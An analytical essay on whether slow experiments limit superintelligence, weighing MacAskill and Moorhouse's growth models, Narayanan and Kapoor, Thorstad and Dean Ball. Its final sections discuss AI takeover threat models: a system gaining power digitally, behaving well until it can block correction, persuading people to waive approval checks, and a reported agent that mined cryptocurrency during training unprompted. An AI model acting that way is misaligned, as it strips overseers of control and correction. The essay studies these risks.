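In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in ability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, fewer than outsiders had typically estimated. Kaplan also plots how well successive models predict text before later training teaches them to solve problems and write code.

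This is encouraging for believers in a software-only explosion, because AI researchers would be improving algorithms. But a modest final training run can follow thousands of experiments, which Kaplan's limit on training compute doesn't include, and he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate compute. Several years of such data would let economists redo Whitfill and Wu's study without guessing what share of compute goes to research.

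### Practice outside the data centre

Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that even if compute were no obstacle and AI took over AI research completely, the resulting systems would not soon be superintelligent at most other things. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed thinks AI that improved only inside a data centre would keep getting better at tests while falling short at the work the tests represent.

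He starts from the premise that AI systems seem to get good at whatever they can practise. Code is unusual because the text is the work itself. For most jobs, the available text is only commentary on the work, so training on it is like teaching a chess program from chess books without any games. Learning more efficiently from data doesn't help if the relevant data don't exist.

Reed doesn't think simulation can fill the gap. Researchers have to know what success looks like before they can simulate it, and even in programming their tests can mislead. He cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions an automatic grader accepted on a popular coding test. Other facts, such as what customers will choose, don't exist until someone offers customers a choice. Reed therefore expects superintelligence to come from the slow work of putting AI to use across the economy.

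Recent models' poor scores on TASTE, the research-proposal test described earlier, support his view. But he probably underrates how useful existing records are. AlphaFold was trained on old measurements, and developers can train forecasting systems on past events that weren't in their earlier training data.

The best reply, which Reed considers himself, is that an AI system doesn't need to have mastered a job beforehand if it can learn very quickly once it starts. Reed answers that researchers in a data centre couldn't tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems, like those that shaped human learning through evolution. But people have learned calculus and chip design, which were not among the problems that shaped their evolution. Researchers could also keep whole games, programming languages and scientific data sets out of training, then measure how fast a new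 system learned them.

Nobody knows whether skill at learning those would carry over to running a company. Even if it did, the system would still need feedback from each new field. It might learn to sell software within days, because customers respond quickly, but it could learn how a new cancer drug affects survival only as fast as patients' results came in.

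## Which arguments about superintelligence does the objection weaken?

The objection most weakens the arguments about superintelligence that depend most on fast science. It is strongest against the claim that AI would change the world within days, weaker against the forecast of a century of progress in a decade, and weakest against the fear that AI could take power from people or cause a catastrophe.

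### Transformation within days

The most dramatic argument goes like this:

1. Soon after AI systems can do AI research, they will make themselves far more intelligent than any person.
2. Systems that intelligent will do in hours the thinking that takes people decades.
3. Developing a new technology takes hardly any time apart from the thinking. (The objection attacks this premise.)

Conclusion: superintelligence will transform the world within days or weeks of its arrival.

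Luuk quotes well-known statements about the speed of self-improvement. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one that takes minutes, hours or days. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 of AI reaching superintelligence in weeks or less. Both timescales describe how fast an AI improves itself. Hospitals and factories would change as fast only if the third premise were true, and the record of drugs, jet engines and reactor fuel contradicts that premise.

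Even a very large advantage over people doesn't imply quick results. In one of Luuk's simulations, where most ideas are worth testing, a superintelligent agent finishes only 1.8 times as fast as an ordinary one. When three in four ideas are worthless, it finishes 7.5 times as fast, but only because the ordinary agent wastes much more time. The superintelligent agent needs 13 steps instead of 12, so if each step is a year-long experiment, it still takes 13 years.

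Few serious authors now defend the third premise. Amodei rejects it, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some waiting is unavoidable, and *Second Thoughts*, which takes superintelligence seriously, says that godlike AI "won't happen overnight". But the idea has not quite disappeared. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, points out in his 2026 essay *2023* that Yudkowsky repeated a version of the mail-order nanotechnology scenario in *Time* magazine. Ball says he would support banning AI development if he thought a system could go from today's knowledge to finished nanotechnology overnight.

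*It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, a reply to Ball, describes a thought experiment in which ten thousand copies of an AI system, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, work in a data centre while the rest of the world stands still. In one day they do about 274 years of thinking. They could presumably prove many theorems and find unnoticed connections between published results. One of the essay's examples is Google's ranking of web pages, which came from noticing that links work like academic citations. But the copies could not take new measurements, so they could not have done the new chemical analysis of a clay layer that led to another of the essay's examples, the theory that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs.

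### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, makes a more careful argument:

1. In the decade after AI matches human researchers, total research effort will grow at least ten-million-fold.
2. If research needed only thinking, about a thousandfold increase would bring a century of progress in that decade.
3. Experiments and equipment raise the requirement to about 10,000-fold. (The objection attacks this premise.)

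Conclusion: a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

The ten-million-fold figure is their conservative case, in which AI becomes 10,000 times as efficient and the computing power for running it grows a thousandfold. A later passage gives a figure of ten billion, but the argument needs only a 10,000-fold increase. The question discussed above about AI research is whether a shortage of computing power would prevent even that.

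Their thousandfold requirement comes from a standard model of research:

growth rate of technology = constant × effort^0.75 × (technology level)^(−2.4)

The 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and the −2.4 for ideas getting harder to find. In the past, effort grew by about 4% a year and technology by about 1.25%. For technology to grow ten times as fast, effort has to jump 21.5-fold and then grow by 40% a year to keep up with the rising difficulty:

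21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 620

If effort grows steadily instead of jumping, it has to double every year, which makes about a thousandfold over the decade.

MacAskill and Moorhouse present the extra factor of ten for experiments and equipment as a cautious assumption. It also agrees with a formula in one of their footnotes:

effort = (cognitive labour)^0.7 × (physical inputs)^0.3

If the physical inputs stay fixed, cognitive labour has to grow by 620^(1/0.7), or about 9,800-fold. But this formula has an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, so enough cognitive labour can make up for any shortage of physical inputs. The premise therefore rules out by assumption the cap that the critics' middle claim is about.

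The same model shows how much that cap would matter. Suppose that cognitive labour becomes unlimited on the first day, that it starts as 70% of research costs, and that physical inputs keep growing by 4% a year. The next ten years would then contain this much progress at the old rate:

| Elasticity of substitution | Years of progress in ten years |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 21 |
| 0.7 | 45 |
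| 0.8 | 88 |
| 0.9 | 236 |

A century of progress in a decade requires an elasticity above about 0.8, which is the top of the range Growiec and colleagues estimated and well above the 0.5 that Benjamin Jones uses. So the forecast is much less secure than a comparison of ten million with 10,000 suggests. It isn't absurd, though, and even an elasticity of 0.5 would double the pace. Better choices of experiment could raise all these figures, because a higher hit rate has the same effect as more equipment.

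In another footnote, which credits the economist Phil Trammell, they come close to conceding the point. As more researchers join, they run out of tasks to do in parallel and have to wait for experiments. If progress rises only with the logarithm of effort, a ten-million-fold increase in effort makes progress about 13 times as fast. This doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find, and they admit in the footnote that "the case no longer seems clear". By the same formula, the 10,000-fold increase that they treat as sufficient in the main text would make progress only about eight times as fast.

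### Waiting once and waiting repeatedly

Some delays don't depend on effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that fixed lags of a few years would postpone the decade of rapid progress but wouldn't prevent it.

That is true when the wait happens only once. If a thousand projects start together and each takes three years to test, nothing arrives for three years and then results arrive at the higher rate. But when each project needs the result of the one before, the wait recurs with every project. Multiplying research effort doesn't remove these delays, so the forecast depends on how long the chains of dependent discoveries are. If a new drug for a chronic condition needs at least two years of human testing, a decade has room for at most five generations of drugs, each building on results from the last. Those five would cover most of a century of ordinary progress if that century contained six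 generations, but only a tenth of it if it contained fifty.

Amodei accounts for delays more directly in his forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year because he expects experiments and equipment to impose an "unavoidable constant delay". Yet he is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which seems much harder to defend than his main forecast because a thousand years of biology would surely contain long chains of discoveries, each depending on the one before.

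Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* responds to Amodei by looking for ways to run experiments faster and collect better data. A reader in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks Amodei is too cautious. This reader argues that AI will supply more intellectual labour than civilisation has ever spent on any topic, so nobody can be confident that the bottlenecks Amodei describes are unavoidable. That's a fair warning against treating today's delays as permanent, but it doesn't show that any particular delay can be avoided. A forecast of rapid progress in biology depends on avoiding most of the important ones.

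MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast is easier to satisfy in this respect because it covers average progress across all fields. They say it could come true with no progress in medicine or particle physics if mathematics, computer science and simulation advanced fast enough. A century of such progress would do little for a patient with heart failure. They acknowledge in a footnote that averages can mislead because of the effect Baumol described.

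### More robots, factories and laboratories

So far the physical inputs have grown at their old rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to expand them too, by designing robots that build factories, power plants and more robots. Human labour would then stop limiting how fast industry can grow.

They estimate that a $100,000 robot working almost around the clock could do $250,000 worth of work a year, which would pay for the robot in less than six months. In their toy example for factories, a fully automated factory takes two years to build another, and three-quarters of all factories are building more, so their number grows 1.75-fold every two years, or about 16-fold in a decade.

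If research equipment grew that fast from the first day, ten years would contain 42 years of progress with an elasticity of 0.5, instead of the 21 in the table. With 0.75, they would contain 93 instead of 61. This is probably the best reply to the objection, because people who make it accept that physical inputs are scarce and propose to supply them.

The 16-fold growth would start slowly, though, because people would have to build the first good general-purpose robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare today's robots to an extremely drunk person. More laboratories would also shorten queues without making cells grow faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if even one country let factories expand without the usual permits, it would soon have most of the world's industry. That might work for steel or solar panels, but it would work less well for aircraft and drugs, because the countries that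 buy them have their own regulators.

### Inventing and using

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. They distinguish inventing new methods from developing products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to get the full benefit of electricity. Replacing the steam engine with an electric motor achieved little by itself. Owners also had to rearrange the building around the production line, retrain their workers and find out by trial what worked.

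They think AI faces the same limits. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars have needed more than two decades of practice because mistakes on the road can kill people. Much of the knowledge inside organisations is tacit, so AI may have to learn separately in each industry or even each company. And societies probably won't allow a rapid increase in experiments that test drugs or economic policies on people.

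An optimist can reply that managers were slow to redesign factories partly because nobody knew the best layout, and AI could work that out sooner. New companies could also start with the new layout instead of rebuilding an old plant. But building a factory would still take time, and a hospital can't close while it tries out a new way of working.

The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly predict what researchers will discover and invent, while Narayanan and Kapoor predict when those discoveries and inventions will change the economy and people's lives. Mathematicians in 2026 already have such discoveries, with little practical effect. But anyone who expects a century of improvement in living standards within a decade has to answer Narayanan and Kapoor's argument as well as Kelly's.

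In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes an earlier step, the growth of AI's intelligence. He argues that defenders of sustained, accelerating self-improvement have given too little evidence for such an extraordinary claim. His reasons for doubt include that ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks appear, and hardware runs into physical limits. Exponential growth in computing power has also often produced only steady gains in performance, as in chess, where programs' ratings rose roughly in a straight line.

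The chess example is less discouraging than it sounds. An extra 400 rating points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so steady growth in the rating means exponential growth in the odds. Thorstad's other reasons are good grounds for doubting the most aggressive forecasts, but they do less to weaken MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case. That case doesn't depend on AI improving itself. It assumes only that AI keeps getting more efficient and companies keep adding chips, with both happening more slowly than today.

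### From slow science to safety

If superintelligence can't remake the world quickly, it may seem that people have little to fear from it. The argument for danger runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will become much better than people at planning, persuasion, software and other skills that bring power.
2. Some of these systems may have harmful aims, or serve people who do.
3. Such a system could turn its abilities into decisive power before anyone stopped it. (The objection attacks this premise.)

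Conclusion: AI could take power from people or cause a catastrophe.

Ball argues against the third premise. He expects machines more intelligent than people within about a decade, but he thinks an AI system that tried to take over the world would fail even without safeguards designed for AI. It would need capital, face complex systems it couldn't predict, and lack knowledge that organisations keep secret or have never written down, and people would be checking many of the steps. His argument relies on the combination of these obstacles rather than any one of them. He still thinks people could misuse AI in ways that might be catastrophic.

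Ball illustrates unpredictability with a dry planet that is about to get rain. He says no intelligence could work out exactly where its rivers and lakes will be in 50 years any faster than nature does. He may be right, but someone who wants water in a particular place can dig a canal. A reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* answers more generally that people cope with the weather partly by forecasting it and partly by preparing for whatever comes. Similarly, a good pinball player keeps the ball where they can still control the next shot.

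Several critics say Ball overestimates how capable an AI would have to be to pose a danger. *What if superintelligence is just weak* argues that an AI system doesn't have to be all-powerful to defeat people, only better than they are. It adds that Ball may be right about the falling apple and overnight nanotechnology, but that the case for danger doesn't depend on either. One commenter says Ball's argument would also prove that humans could never cause human extinction. That goes a little too far, since Ball could answer that no person or government has ever taken over the world. But people have seized whole countries despite needing money, facing unpredictable rivals and lacking much secret information.

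The number of steps matters less than Ball suggests if the system is good enough at each one. Suppose a plan has ten steps that must all succeed. The plan has a 35% chance of success if each step has a 90% chance, and a 90% chance if each step has a 99% chance. A capable planner may also have a second route when a step fails. *If Anyone Builds It* makes a similar point by observing that the former world chess champion Magnus Carlsen could give most players a rook and still win. The comparison has limits, because even Carlsen couldn't win with only a king, and because a chess player sees the whole board and learns the result of each move at once.

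### What harmful projects can skip

Much of the evidence that science is slow comes from work on living things and heavy machinery. Persuasion, software and strategy need far fewer physical experiments. A system that writes software can test it in seconds, and one that tries to persuade people can see how they respond. Luuk argues that AI could not quickly invent new physical technologies, but agrees that it might gain power quickly where everything it needs is digital.

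A system might also cause a catastrophe without inventing anything, in which case slow science would offer no protection. One of Luuk's routes to catastrophe is a "disaster waiting to happen", in which a dangerous capability already exists behind only a weak barrier. He also notes that rulers of ordinary ability have done enormous harm because they controlled armies, budgets and officials.

Harmful projects also avoid some of the longest delays. A drug company spends years proving that its product works and is safe, while somebody who wants to cause harm doesn't need to prove safety or get a regulator's approval. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* makes a related point that laws on AI could hold back law-abiding users without hindering malicious ones. Defenders often do face these delays. For example, they must test a new vaccine before giving it to millions of healthy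 people, so slow science can make a catastrophe worse.

People's slowness delays the benefits of AI, but it also delays their response to danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times as fast while people think at their usual speed. The 13-day Cuban missile crisis would then have lasted 31 hours.

However, secrecy also makes a project harder. A hidden project still needs supplies, buildings and helpers, all of which can reveal it. It can't test openly, and a failed attempt warns everyone. Soviet spies obtained detailed information about the American atomic bomb by 1945, but the Soviet Union didn't test its own until August 1949, because it still had to find uranium and build reactors and factories. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and years to work, yet its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed far fewer people than it could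 have. The cult failed partly because it lacked skill, though, and AI might supply that.

The objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt a sudden, secret takeover that depends on new physical inventions. It is a far weaker reason to doubt a takeover that uses existing tools, and hardly any reason to doubt one in which people hand over control themselves.

### Control that people hand over

*What if superintelligence is just weak* compares AI to a tiger cub, whose owner should be thinking about the animal it will be in a year. It describes a future in which AI runs factories, laboratories, the media and the armed forces. Such a system would already have most of the capital, knowledge and access that Ball says it would lack. Ball himself imagines a future Claude so embedded in American infrastructure and large organisations that people would struggle to picture life without it.

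This could take decades, so it is compatible with everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about slow adoption. A reply beneath Ball's essay suggests a better test than predicting rivers, which is whether AI will be able to do every task the economy needs, including building the machines that make advanced chips. Its writer agrees with Ball that a takeover is unlikely until then, because AI systems that got rid of people would have nobody to maintain their hardware. But people already do all those tasks, so an AI system wouldn't need impossible foresight to do them.

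On this view, slow progress in robotics and manufacturing gives people more time, which Ball thinks they can use to correct faults in AI systems as they appear. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* argues that this works only while people can still correct the systems, and that nobody may notice when a system becomes able to prevent correction. Extra years of testing would help a great deal if dangerous faults show up in weaker systems first, but much less if a system behaved well until it had enough control to stop doing so.

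In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, which gives people many chances to intervene. But risks can also arise before deployment. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* describes an AI agent that began mining cryptocurrency in March 2026, while its developers were still training it and without anyone telling it to. Luuk's model is still consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's broader point that much of an AI system's power depends on what people let it do. In the model, giving a digital task ten extra steps that need authorisation cuts a superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold.

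The agent in the model can't get round those steps. In practice, a rule that a person must approve an action holds only as long as people enforce it, unlike a physical limit such as the time a cell takes to divide. Real companies face pressure to remove such checks because they take time and money, and a capable system might persuade people to waive them.
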